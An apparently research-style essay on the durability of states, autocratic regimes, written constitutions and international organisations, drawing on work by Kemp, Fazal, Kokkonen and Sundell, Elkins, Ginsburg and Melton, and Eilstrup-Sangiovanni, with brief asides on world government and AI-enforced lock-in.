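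Inequality is central to *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp's book on the history and future of collapse. He calls large, hierarchical societies "Goliaths" because, according to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, the features that make them look strong, such as autocracy and complexity, hide weaknesses. In the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'*, he says elites extract more and more wealth from people and land, which leads to infighting, corruption, worse health and bad decisions, until a war, a disease or a change in climate causes the weakened society to collapse. He says rising inequality consistently came before collapse, for instance among the Classic Maya and in Han China and the western Roman Empire.

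*The People's History of Collapse*, a sympathetic discussion of the book, agrees that inequality makes states fragile and adds that democratic participation makes societies more resilient. The main weakness of the argument about inequality is that it lacks a comparison. If inequality rises in most states, it will come before most collapses whether or not it causes them. A fair test would compare the hazards of more and less equal states of the same age. MOROS doesn't record why states ended, and Kemp lists adding the causes as future work.

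Kemp also thinks that the end of many premodern states was good for the people who lived through it, because so many of those states were predatory. So we can't call a long-lived state a success without considering what it did while it lasted.

### From premodern states to modern ones

Almost all of this evidence concerns farming societies without modern medicine, industry or mass education. In a statement from the University of Exeter, Scheffer says that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier ones. Kemp is more cautious and says it is unclear whether today's interconnected world follows the same pattern.

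*Cliopatria*, a database that maps political entities from 3400 BC to 2024, allows a rough comparison across that period. It contains nearly 700 entities that lasted at least 50 years and reached at least 100,000 square kilometres. The largest, including the British Empire, arose after 1500. Most of the largest lasted only a few centuries, as did most of the smaller ones, so size doesn't seem to have made them last longer. The sample can't settle the argument about young states because it excludes those that lasted less than 50 years.

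Studies of modern political regimes, which can change while the state survives, find other hazard patterns. *Cliophysics*, a 2010 study of African countries, found that in some countries the hazard was high for a new regime, fell as the government established itself, and rose again later. Other countries showed different patterns. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (2026) measured how long countries kept roughly the same set of institutions. Most sets changed quickly, but some lasted far longer than would be expected if the hazard were constant.

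The curve that fits those durations is close to the point at which the average lifespan is no longer defined, because rare, very long cases dominate the average. On such a curve, a set of institutions has roughly an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, such as another 50 years after the first 50. This would give long-lived institutions much better prospects than anything in the premodern data. But modern records cover only a few generations, and a curve that fits them could easily fail over a thousand years. The pattern could also come from a mixture of sturdy and flimsy regimes, like the one described earlier.

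## How rule ends: conquest, coups and succession

The databases of premodern states record when a state ended, but usually not why. Political scientists have studied the causes separately, mostly for modern states and for European monarchies. Some causes, such as invasion, require a rival state, but others could bring down even a world government.

### Conquest

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, so her definition includes annexation but not revolution. According to her book *State Death*, nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer exist.

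*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, or about 43 in total. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. The world then had about a third as many states as now, so a state's chance of disappearing was roughly 0.5% a year. This is close to the figure for premodern empires, although the definitions differ. At the same rate, the world today would lose about one state a year.

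Violent deaths of states have been rare since 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States wanted new governments there and left the borders unchanged. Far more states have ended by choice, through unifications like Germany's and Yemen's or break-ups like Czechoslovakia's (Fazal, quoted in The Weaker Party, *What's the difference?*, 2022).

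About half of the states that lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, and nationalist resistance to the conqueror made this more likely. Kuwait regained its independence after seven months, while Poland did not exist as a state from 1795 to 1918.

Fazal attributes the change to a norm, or shared standard of behavior, against conquest. Governments wrote it into the Covenant of the League of Nations in 1919, the Kellogg–Briand Pact in 1928 and the UN Charter. After 1945, the United States had the power and the will to enforce it. Some states comply because they have no territorial ambitions, some because they fear punishment, and others because they see territorial disputes as a major cause of war and want to avoid them.

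But at about the same time, nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, and growing trade let countries obtain foreign resources without seizing land. Fazal treats these changes as reasons the norm took hold. They could also have reduced conquest directly, in which case the norm might matter less than it seems to.

The political scientist Douglas Lemke has tested the norm on a wider set of cases. His *How States Die* includes "territorial contenders", such as Somaliland, which control territory without international recognition. One chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), finds that in the developing world, only these contenders became less likely to die after 1945, even though the norm should protect recognised states. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since Lemke counts Somalia's collapse in 1991 as a state death, and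 a norm against conquest could not have prevented that. Still, if the effect on recognised states depends on including the developed world, alliances and nuclear deterrence seem to be serious alternative explanations.

Fazal wrote her 2022 article weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She argued that installing a puppet government in Kyiv would not challenge the norm against conquest itself, that annexing part of the country would weaken it if other states acquiesced, and that absorbing all of Ukraine could destroy it. That September, Russia declared four Ukrainian regions annexed, which is closest to her second case. A year later, Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh by force and ended its unrecognised government. This didn't clearly break the norm, because other states already regarded the land as Azerbaijan's, but it shows how little the norm protects unrecognised governments.

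The norm's survival so far is weak evidence of how long it will last. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would still have had about a 44% chance of lasting from 1945 to 2026. Fazal notes that other norms have disappeared, such as settling quarrels by duel and formally declaring war. *State Death* also warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

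### Succession

A ruler's death can endanger a regime as much as an invasion can. In Europe between 1000 and 1800, successions often led to civil wars and wars between states, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022).

A ruler is in danger with or without an heir. Powerful supporters stay loyal because he rewards them. If he has no heir, they expect a struggle when he dies and may decide to overthrow him before then. If he names one, they can expect the next ruler to keep rewarding them, so they have a reason to wait. But the heir gains from the ruler's death and may try to take power sooner.

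The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is usually young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, usually by an elite choosing from a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, under which the throne goes to the ruler's eldest brother. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

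| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap to successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Depositions per century of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

(The last row follows from the shares deposed and the average reigns.)

Kokkonen and Sundell found that the hazard of deposition was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election when they allowed only for trends over time, and 63% lower when they also allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the state's age. The hazard under agnatic seniority was at least as high as under election, which suggests that a ruler whose heir is nearly the same age is no safer than one with no clear heir.

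Kings may have adopted primogeniture only where they were already secure. Kokkonen and Sundell addressed this by comparing states with themselves under different rules, and the hazard was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture. This removes permanent differences between countries, but a king could have grown stronger first and then changed the rule. The coding may also slightly overstate the benefit of primogeniture, because a new succession law counted only if a successor took the throne under it and survived his first year, which excludes laws that failed immediately.

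Primogeniture may have helped states survive too. Of the 19 states that used it throughout, ten were still independent at the end of the period, and a foreign power had conquered only one, Mallorca. The other eight joined another state peacefully, nearly always because one person inherited both thrones. All 11 states that kept to election or agnatic seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Location could explain much of this, though, since Serbia, Bosnia and the Byzantine Empire were in the path of the Ottomans, and Kiev was in the path of the Mongols. Primogeniture also had a drawback in war, since it could put a child or an incompetent on the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell found that it made foreign powers more likely to depose a ruler at first, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries.

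Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, instead attribute long reigns in western Europe to feudalism. Christian kings there and Muslim sultans stayed in power for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but the kings later lasted much longer. European kings relied on local lords for soldiers, so the lords could bargain with them and limit their power. Sultans relied on mamluks, military slaves from non-Muslim lands, so local notables had little leverage over them.

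Primogeniture can't explain how the divergence began, because reigns in Europe started to lengthen centuries before it became widespread. But Kokkonen and Sundell's data give only mixed support to the idea that limits on royal power made kings safer. Across countries, monarchs in states with parliaments were deposed at about half the rate of those in states without them. Comparisons within each state showed no effect of parliaments but still showed an effect of primogeniture.

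### Coups and revolts

The best evidence on modern dictatorships is Geddes and colleagues' data on 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of ending each year, and monarchies only about 2%. Even at 2%, only about one regime in seven would last a century.

Most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those exits, according to work by the political scientist Milan Svolik that Kokkonen and Sundell cite. In Geddes and colleagues' data, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy.

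How a regime ends depends heavily on what its leaders expect to happen to them. Geddes and colleagues call a regime personalist if one person controls policy and appointments. Leaders of personalist regimes faced exile, prison or death 69% of the time when they fell, compared with 37% for leaders of dominant-party regimes. Personalist leaders therefore have good reason to resist giving up power, and force ended more than 80% of their regimes. Fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones. These comparisons don't adjust for other factors, so the conditions that led to forced endings may also have prevented democracy.

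Democracies change leaders regularly while keeping the same rules for succession. They can still end through a coup, or because an elected leader changes the rules. Of the four Arab countries whose regimes fell in 2011–12, Geddes and colleagues could list only Tunisia as a democracy in 2014. In 2021, Tunisia's elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. Coups clearly still happen, but a list of recent cases isn't enough to estimate a hazard rate for democracies.

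### If dictators didn't age

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, according to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). In *Evil Shortage* (2010), he argues that the Soviet Union fell because a milder generation, including Mikhail Gorbachev, had taken over and wasn't ruthless enough to keep power. He gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if Stalin hadn't aged, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours.

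Anders Sandberg, who researches the long-term future, estimates that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, because most lose power before old age can end their rule (cited by Forethought).

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Caplan's is about what changed the policies of two regimes that had outlived their founders, while Sandberg's is about how long dictators in general keep their jobs. An average gain of four years could mean four more years for every dictator, or 200 more for one in fifty and none for the rest. The second would be much more worrying for anyone concerned about permanent dictatorship.

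Caplan's 80% still seems too high. Stalin died in 1953, so it implies a risk of removal of only about 0.3% a year. In Geddes and colleagues' data, rivals removed about 5% of rulers a year even in monarchies, the safest kind of autocracy. Stalin was surely safer than most dictators, but for Caplan's figure to be right, he would have had to be more than ten times safer than the average modern monarch.

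Caplan's claim about generations is more plausible. The Scholar's Stage's *As the Generations Churn* describes the men who took over from Stalin as builders of the Soviet state who wanted to keep its institutions and give them firmer rules. Gorbachev came to power 32 years after Stalin's death, when that generation was dying out. But Caplan himself names another cause, saying that party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

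### Under a single world authority

A world government would have no neighbours to invade it and no richer foreign society to undermine its supporters' beliefs. It could also keep to policies that would now put a state at too great a disadvantage against its rivals. Forethought gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation and rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

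Succession, coups and revolts would remain, as would new technologies that change what people believe or which groups hold power. Forethought argues that AI could deal with most of these as well. Regions could still try to break away, as the Soviet republics did, and wars that now count as conquest would count as civil wars.

Removing foreign enemies could also change the dangers a government faces from within. Kokkonen and Sundell found that domestic rivals were more likely to depose monarchs in states under heavy foreign threat, so a world government might face fewer coups. But Fazal cites work by the political scientist Boaz Atzili suggesting that secure borders let weak governments decay. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend his borders. If a world government decayed in this way, there would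 be no outside coalition to restore it, like the one that restored Kuwait's government.

A world government could last longer than other states because no rival could conquer it. As a rough guide to how much longer, suppose that states have a 0.5% chance of ending each year and that conquest causes 70% of endings, the share in Bennett's simulation of premodern states. Without conquest, and with the other dangers unchanged, the annual chance of ending would fall to 0.15%. The mean lifespan would rise from 200 years to about 670, and the chance of lasting a millennium from 0.7% to 22%. But the chance of lasting 10,000 years would still be only about 1 in 3 million.

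## How long written constitutions last, and which designs last longer

A national or world government that wanted to bind its successors would probably start by writing a constitution. Written constitutions end far more often than states do, and the state usually continues under a new one. Researchers also know more about why constitutions end than about why states do, because they can compare the texts of constitutions as well as their dates.

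Much of the evidence comes from *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2009) and its earlier drafts. In the July 2007 draft, Elkins and colleagues covered every independent state from 1789 to 2006 except the United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution. They found 792 constitutions. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force.

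Elkins and colleagues call a constitutional change an amendment if it follows the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and a replacement if it doesn't. By this rule, the US constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because the delegates in Philadelphia ignored the Articles' amendment procedure. The rule is based only on procedure, but it also separates small changes in content from large ones fairly well. Across 92 features, amended constitutions correlate with their earlier versions at 0.98, while replacements correlate with their predecessors at only 0.53.

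### What the different averages measure

Published figures for the typical lifespan range from 8 to 19 years, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8 years | The median length so far, counting a constitution still in force as if it had just ended |
| 9 years | Probably an updated version of the same median |
| 15 to 17 years | The mean length so far, in successive versions of the data |
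| 18 or 19 years | The age by which half of constitutions can be expected to end, allowing for those still in force |

The 2006 draft by Elkins and colleagues gives a median lifespan of 8 years and a mean of 14.9. It doesn't explain how it treats constitutions still in force, but it must include some, such as that of the United States, because its figures for North America (a mean of 39 years and a standard deviation of 62) would otherwise be impossible. The mean was 16 years in the University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007) and 17 in the July 2007 draft, as the team added cases.

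The 18-year figure comes from the survival curve in the July 2007 draft, in which half of constitutions end by that age and 19% reach 50. The 19-year figure comes from the book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. According to one description of it, half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, but the publisher's version of the same sentence has "nine". Other accounts call the 19 an average, but it is best read as a median because it is so close to the 18. It also happens to be the lifespan Thomas Jefferson proposed for every constitution, as Elkins and colleagues note in the book's *Conclusion*.

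The mean lifespan that a new constitution can expect is longer than any of these figures. The statistical model in the July 2007 draft covers 571 endings in 12,454 years of observation. Dividing endings by years, as with the French constitutions earlier, gives a hazard of about 4.6% a year, or an expected life of about 22 years. That hazard is roughly nine times that of premodern states.

### Whether constitutions become safer with age

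The team's estimates of how the hazard changes with age have varied a lot. In the 2006 draft it peaks in the early forties and again at about 140, in the 2007 draft it peaks at about 10 and 35, and in the book it has a single peak at 15. On I-CONnect, Elkins put the hazard at about 2.7% a year at the peak and 2% by age 50. These rates look too low for the whole collection, since even at a constant 2.7% about 60% of constitutions would still be in force after 19 years, not half. The ages of the peaks depend on the data and the method, but in all three versions the hazard is falling by about age 50.

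The number of very old constitutions also suggests that a constitution's yearly risk of ending falls with age. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) found that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had reached the age of 100. Most of the others had been adopted too recently to do so. If about a quarter were adopted early enough, as the dates in the 2006 draft suggest, then around 6% of those reached 100. If the yearly risk had stayed at 4.6%, only about 1% would have.

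This could again reflect a mix of durable and fragile institutions, with most of the old constitutions coming from stable countries. Old constitutions also still get replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years. Even with only a 2% chance of replacement each year, about 1 constitution in 600 million would last another thousand years.

### Differences between regions and periods

The July 2007 draft gives the mean lifespan of constitutions as 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844 and Haiti 24, together about 7% of the world's total.

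The law lecturer Brian Christopher Jones published newer regional figures in November 2025. Constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada had lasted 43 years on average, those in Oceania 52, and those in Latin America and the Caribbean 15. Jones counts the United Kingdom as having had one constitution since 1689. Without the United Kingdom, the average for Western Europe, the United States and Canada would be about 40 years.

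Elkins and colleagues seem to disagree with Jones about whether constitutions are becoming more durable. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted an average of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since. After adjusting for other factors, they still found that more recently written constitutions were more likely to end in any given year. Jones finds that several regions have written fewer constitutions since 1945. He also reports that in Latin America and the Caribbean, constitutions from before 1945 lasted about 18 years on average, and later ones 31.

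But the mean for all constitutions in that region is 15 years, and an overall mean can't be lower than the means of both its parts. The figures of 18 and 31 are presumably averages of each country's average, so Costa Rica's single post-war constitution, now 77 years old, counts for as much as the Dominican Republic's ten. Jones also leaves out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, where many of the new constitutions of the past eighty years come from. Constitutions could therefore be lasting longer in the regions Jones covers while their average life worldwide gets shorter.

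The latest version of the data runs to the end of 2025, according to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* It adds 74 amendments and four new constitutions: Tunisia's of 2022, Gabon's and Togo's of 2024, and Guinea's of 2025. Gabon's and Guinea's followed the coups mentioned earlier. Syria suspended its constitution in 2025 and adopted an interim charter. New constitutions were on the political agenda in Turkey and Venezuela that year, according to ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building*, but such efforts often fail. Chilean voters, for example, rejected drafts in 2022 and 2023, so the country kept its much-amended 1980 constitution.

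### Why anyone keeps to a constitution

The book's chapter *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2009) sets out a theory of renegotiation, in which a constitution is a bargain among the groups that hold power. Each group compares what it expects to get under the existing bargain with what it expects to get by reopening it, allowing for the effort and risk involved. The constitution survives as long as every group strong enough to overturn it expects to do better by keeping it. A war, a coup or a change in the groups' wealth or size can lead one of them to expect more from a new bargain.

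The July 2007 draft applies the idea to presidents and other chief executives. A president who finds a limit inconvenient can obey it, change it lawfully through an amendment or a favorable court ruling, or replace the constitution. Latin American presidents facing limits on re-election have done all three. Mexico's presidents obeyed theirs, while presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had theirs amended in the 1990s and 2000s. Getúlio Vargas, whom Brazil's 1934 constitution barred from re-election, declared it void in 1937 and issued another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela also replaced constitutions that restricted them.

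Courts have no army, so a constitution needs other people to defend it. If a president breaks the rules, citizens and rival politicians are better off if they all resist, but anyone who resists alone is worse off than if they had done nothing, so each waits to see what the others will do. A written limit helps them act together, because everyone can see when a president has crossed it and knows that the others can see it too.

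In the team's model, a coup more than doubles the risk that a constitution will end at any given time, and defeat in war raises that risk by about half. More than half of constitutions still survive such shocks.

### Inclusion, flexibility and specificity

The theory suggests that some designs should last longer than others. *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2009) compares the effect of design on a constitution's risk of ending with the effect of helmets on a motorcyclist's risk of death. Helmets reduce deaths by about 39%, and the effect of design is almost as large. The book names three features that help constitutions last, but the evidence for each is weaker than the comparison suggests.

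**Inclusion** means involving many groups in writing and approving a constitution, and in politics afterwards. People who took part are more likely to know what the text contains and to defend it. For example, citizens submitted proposals for Brazil's 1988 constitution, which is long and unwieldy but has lasted much longer than most in Latin America.

The statistical support is mixed. The 2006 draft found no effect of public approval. The 2007 draft found that approval by referendum or an elected convention reduced the hazard in democracies but raised it in autocracies, where a referendum may be only for show. The difference between the effects in democracies and autocracies was barely significant. Causation is also hard to establish, since groups that can agree on an open process may already get on well enough to keep any reasonable constitution.

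**Flexibility** means people can update a constitution without discarding it, by amendment or through the courts. This has by far the largest estimated effect. The team used each constitution's amendment procedure to predict how often the country would amend it. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. If the easier one kept surviving at that rate, its chance of lasting a millennium would be about 1 in 1,250.

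Part of this result follows from the definitions. Where amendment is easy, politicians can make sweeping changes by amendment, and the constitution counts as surviving. South Korea, for example, has completely overhauled its constitution by amendment more than once. The same kind of change counts as a replacement if politicians ignore the amendment procedure, as they may have to where amendment is hard.

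The measure of flexibility is also questionable, because Ginsburg and Melton later studied 790 constitutions and found that the formal rules were never a statistically significant predictor of how often countries amended them. Countries seem to differ more in their amendment habits than in their procedures. The evidence on courts is no firmer. In the 2007 draft, giving a court the power to review laws cut the hazard by 43%, but in the draft from nine months earlier, it nearly tripled the hazard. The team suspected that the earlier result reflected when the constitutions were written, because newer ones more often provide for review and also tend to be shorter-lived.

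**Specificity** means covering many subjects in detail. In the 2007 draft, the longest constitutions had only about a quarter of the hazard of the shortest, although the team had expected detail to be harmful because a long text gives politicians more to quarrel over. The draft describes longer constitutions as only slightly more durable, probably because a few very long texts, such as India's at 115,000 words, make the range of lengths so wide.

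Ginsburg and Melton offer several reasons why detail might help a constitution last. Agreeing on it requires trust, it makes the rules clearer in a crisis, and it can include promises that give powerful groups a stake in the constitution. These reasons are plausible, but the team adopted them after the data contradicted its first prediction. If the trust came before the constitution, adding detail to the constitution of a country that lacks such trust would achieve little.

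Some of the risk that a constitution will fail is outside its drafters' control. Elkins and colleagues found a higher risk in ethnically divided countries and a lower risk in richer ones. Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015) extended their model in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* and found that natural endowments, ethnic or genetic diversity and historical legacies also affected the risk.

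### Norway and the United States

Norway's constitution of 1814 is the second-oldest still in force, after that of the United States, and Ginsburg and Melton recommend it as the better model. Its drafting was unusually inclusive for the time, with 37 peasants among the 112 delegates. It was also detailed, and only three of the 37 national constitutions written by then were longer.

Norway and the United States differ most in how they amend their constitutions. In Norway, an amendment must be proposed in one parliament and approved by a two-thirds majority in the next, after a general election. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Norwegian scholars have counted 316 amendments to Norway's constitution since 1814, while the US Constitution has 27. Through its amendments, Norway went from a powerful monarchy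 to parliamentary government, extended the vote to all adults, and separated church and state.

Ginsburg and Melton say this flexibility may be the key to Norway's success. But the US constitution has lasted even longer with a rigid amendment rule. Elkins and colleagues treat it as an outlier, like Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking for most of her life. Americans have also changed their constitution a great deal through court rulings, so it is more flexible in practice than its amendment rule suggests. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* criticises most rankings of flexibility for relying on the text of the rules.

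The Netherlands is another awkward case. According to Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *The Netherlands Constitution*, its amendment rule is fairly rigid, and its courts cannot strike down laws as unconstitutional. The Dutch constitution had lasted two centuries even though the Dutch had amended it in only 23 different years, compared with 77 for the Norwegians. Their amendments were large. The 1848 revision altered 114 provisions, and some scholars regard the result as a new constitution.

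We can't tell which design is best from three famous survivors, because we would also need to know how many constitutions with similar designs failed. Of the 37 written by 1814, only those of Norway and the United States survive. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) also reports that Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published the comparison, which is a possible conflict of interest.

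### Clauses that nobody may amend

Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change lawfully. Requiring a two-thirds vote is a mild form, and an unamendable clause is the strongest. Norway's constitution forbids amendments that contradict its principles or alter its spirit. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, protects human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the division of the country into federal states from amendment.

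Germany's protected principles have lasted 77 years. It is hard to know how much Article 79(3) contributed, because Germany has also been rich, allied to other democracies and free of coups throughout that time.

An unamendable clause can't bind people who replace the whole constitution. The clause gets its legal force from the constitution that contains it, while a new constitution gets its authority from somewhere else, such as a referendum, a revolution or an occupying army. Elkins and colleagues define a replacement as a change made without following the old amendment procedure, so making that procedure stricter does nothing to prevent one. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law itself expires when a constitution freely chosen by the German people takes effect.

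Bans on constitutional amendment have failed in several countries. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 banned all amendments until 1838, but the country had a new constitution by 1831. The French parliament banned any proposal to abolish the republican form of government in 1884, then gave Marshal Pétain the power to abolish it in 1940. Tunisia's 2014 constitution protected several clauses from amendment, but they all lapsed when President Saied replaced the text in 2022. The French ban returned in the constitutions of 1946 and 1958 because enough people still wanted a republic.

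These clauses can still be useful, because a leader who wants to break a protected rule may have to discard the constitution openly, which gives opponents a clear signal to resist. But if Elkins and colleagues are right about flexibility, protecting too many rules also makes replacement more likely. This would change if AI systems kept enforcing an old text whatever people decided, but every constitution so far has relied on people to enforce it.

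### In force but not obeyed

A protected rule can also fail while its constitution stays in force. El Salvador's 1983 constitution forbids any amendment to the principle that the presidency must change hands. In 2021, allies of President Nayib Bukele in the legislature replaced the country's top constitutional judges, and the new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term. He won it in 2024, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Jones's list, published that November, still shows the constitution as in force and 42 years old.

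Many other countries have become less democratic without replacing their constitutions. The 2006 draft by Elkins and colleagues covers 87 large shifts towards authoritarian rule between 1964 and 2002. Only 24% of them happened within a year of a new constitution, compared with 48% of large shifts towards democracy. A leader who already controls the courts and the legislature has little reason to write a new one. Elkins and colleagues describe constitutions that a government has informally suspended as on life support, but they count them as surviving in their data.

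A constitution's formal lifespan therefore overstates how long it restrains the people in power. A regime can also outlast its constitutions, as Napoleon's did. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions under a regime that Elkins and colleagues describe as consistently authoritarian.

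## How international organisations die and what replaces them

A ban on a dangerous technology would have to bind many countries, so governments would probably entrust it to an international organisation. Political scientists long assumed that such organisations rarely end, because setting one up takes years of negotiation, members adapt their own laws and offices to it, and its staff have jobs to protect. They therefore expected governments to prefer reforming an old organisation to building a new one. The main dissenters were realists, who see international organisations as tools of powerful states and expect them to end when power shifts.

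Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What kills international organisations?* (2020) compares the organisations that ended with those that survived. Her data cover bodies that governments have created by treaty since 1815, with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. Of the 561 founded by 2005, 218 had ended by 2015 (the paper gives 216, using a slightly different version of the data). An organisation counts as ended if its treaty expires, its members dissolve it, another body absorbs or succeeds it, or it shows no activity for ten years.

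### How long they last

The organisations that ended had lasted an average of 23 years, but this average excludes the 343 that still existed. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) accounts for organisations that still existed and finds a median lifespan of about 65 years in a sample of 150. The true figure may be a little lower, because Debre and Dijkstra added six prominent organisations, including the UN and NATO, to a random sample.

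An international organisation's risk of ending falls with age. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, it is high for the first three decades and levels off at about age 50. If the risk were constant, a median lifespan of 65 years would mean a 1.1% chance of ending each year, about twice the figure for premodern states and a quarter of that for constitutions. That constant rate would have left at most seven of the 24 organisations founded before 1900 still working in 2015, but 11 were. As with constitutions, the falling risk could just reflect a mix of sturdy and flimsy organisations, and historians may have lost track of some short-lived early ones.

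### Wars and other shocks

The hazard depends much more on what is happening in the world than on age. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives the share of existing organisations that ended in each period, adjusted to a rate per decade:

| Period | Main shock | Share ending per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1913 | None | 3% |
| 1914–1923 | First World War | 35% |
| 1924–1928 | None | 0% |
| 1929–1938 | Great Depression | 22% |
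| 1939–1949 | Second World War | 27% |
| 1950–1955 | None | 19% |
| 1956–1967 | Decolonisation | 19% |
| 1968–1978 | None | 8% |
| 1979–1988 | None | 6% |
| 1989–1998 | End of the Cold War | 18% |
| 1999–2016 | None | 6% |

Governments created 48 international organisations between 1815 and 1914, and only one of them ended before the First World War. Someone estimating in 1913 how often organisations end would have put the rate close to zero, just before about a third of all organisations disappeared. Estimates based on the calm years since 1999 could also be too low. That so many organisations ended at around the same time also suggests that an organisation and its backup would often fail together.

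Technical organisations, such as those that standardise weights or postal services, did better in both world wars. In 1914–1923, 11% of them ended, compared with 46% of the rest. In 1939–1949, it was 16% compared with 38%. The Depression seems to be an exception, with 29% of technical bodies ending and 24% of others, perhaps because governments stopped paying for them. (These two figures can't both be right, since the share for all organisations was 22%.)

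Over the whole two centuries, security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. When a technical body ended, another usually took over its work, whereas members more often dissolved a security body or let it lapse. This is a concern for existential risk because an organisation that polices dangerous weapons would be a security organisation.

Organisations with more members seem to last longer, which surprised scholars who had found that small groups cooperate more easily. Organisations that ended between 1968 and 1978 had eight members on average, and the survivors had 28. Part of this gap is probably reverse causation, because successful organisations attract members. The gap nearly vanished in the Second World War, when organisations that ended had 20 members on average and the survivors had 23.

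Having their own income helped several organisations survive crises. The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856 to keep the river open to shipping, charged tolls and could borrow from private lenders. This kept it solvent during the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 and the Depression. The Bank for International Settlements opened in 1930 to handle Germany's war reparations, which ended two years later. In 1944, the conference that created the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's liquidation. The bank survived because it earned its own income and because European central bankers, who used it to cooperate with one another, lobbied for it.

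The Danube Commission had money, but it did not survive a change in who controlled the river. Germany stopped cooperating in 1936, and after the Second World War the Soviet Union, which controlled the votes of all but one of the countries along the Danube, refused to revive the commission. The similar commission for the Rhine dates from 1815 and still operates, largely because the western Allies controlled that river after the war.

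### Organisations that exist but do little

These figures count an organisation as alive even if it achieves nothing. In 2018, the political scientist Julia Gray found that only half of the international economic organisations she studied were functioning (cited in Dijkstra and Debre, 2022, *The Death of Major International Organizations*). The rest were dead or "zombies", which continue to operate without making progress on their mandates.

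An organisation can remain a zombie for a long time. A European body for standardising railways, founded in 1882, counts as a survivor of the First World War because it existed until 1938, but a struggle between France and Germany deadlocked it from 1914. Zombies can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed in 2012.

So an organisation with an even chance of existing after 65 years has a less than even chance of still doing its job. Gray's result covers only economic organisations, and nobody has measured activity for all the others. A zombie organisation could be worse than none, because governments may not build a replacement while the old one seems to be in place.

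### Large secretariats and flexible rules

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's design affects its chance of survival. They distinguished death, in which the work stops, from replacement by a new organisation and absorption into an existing one. By 2014, 36 of the 150 organisations they studied had died, 16 had been replaced, nine had been absorbed and 89 still existed.

The size of the secretariat had by far the clearest effect on whether an organisation died. The estimates imply that having more than 50 staff cut an organisation's risk of dying at any given time by about 77% over the whole period, and by 89% after 1945. Staff can broker compromises between members, find new tasks and lobby for money. For example, when the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency persuaded other governments to pay more.

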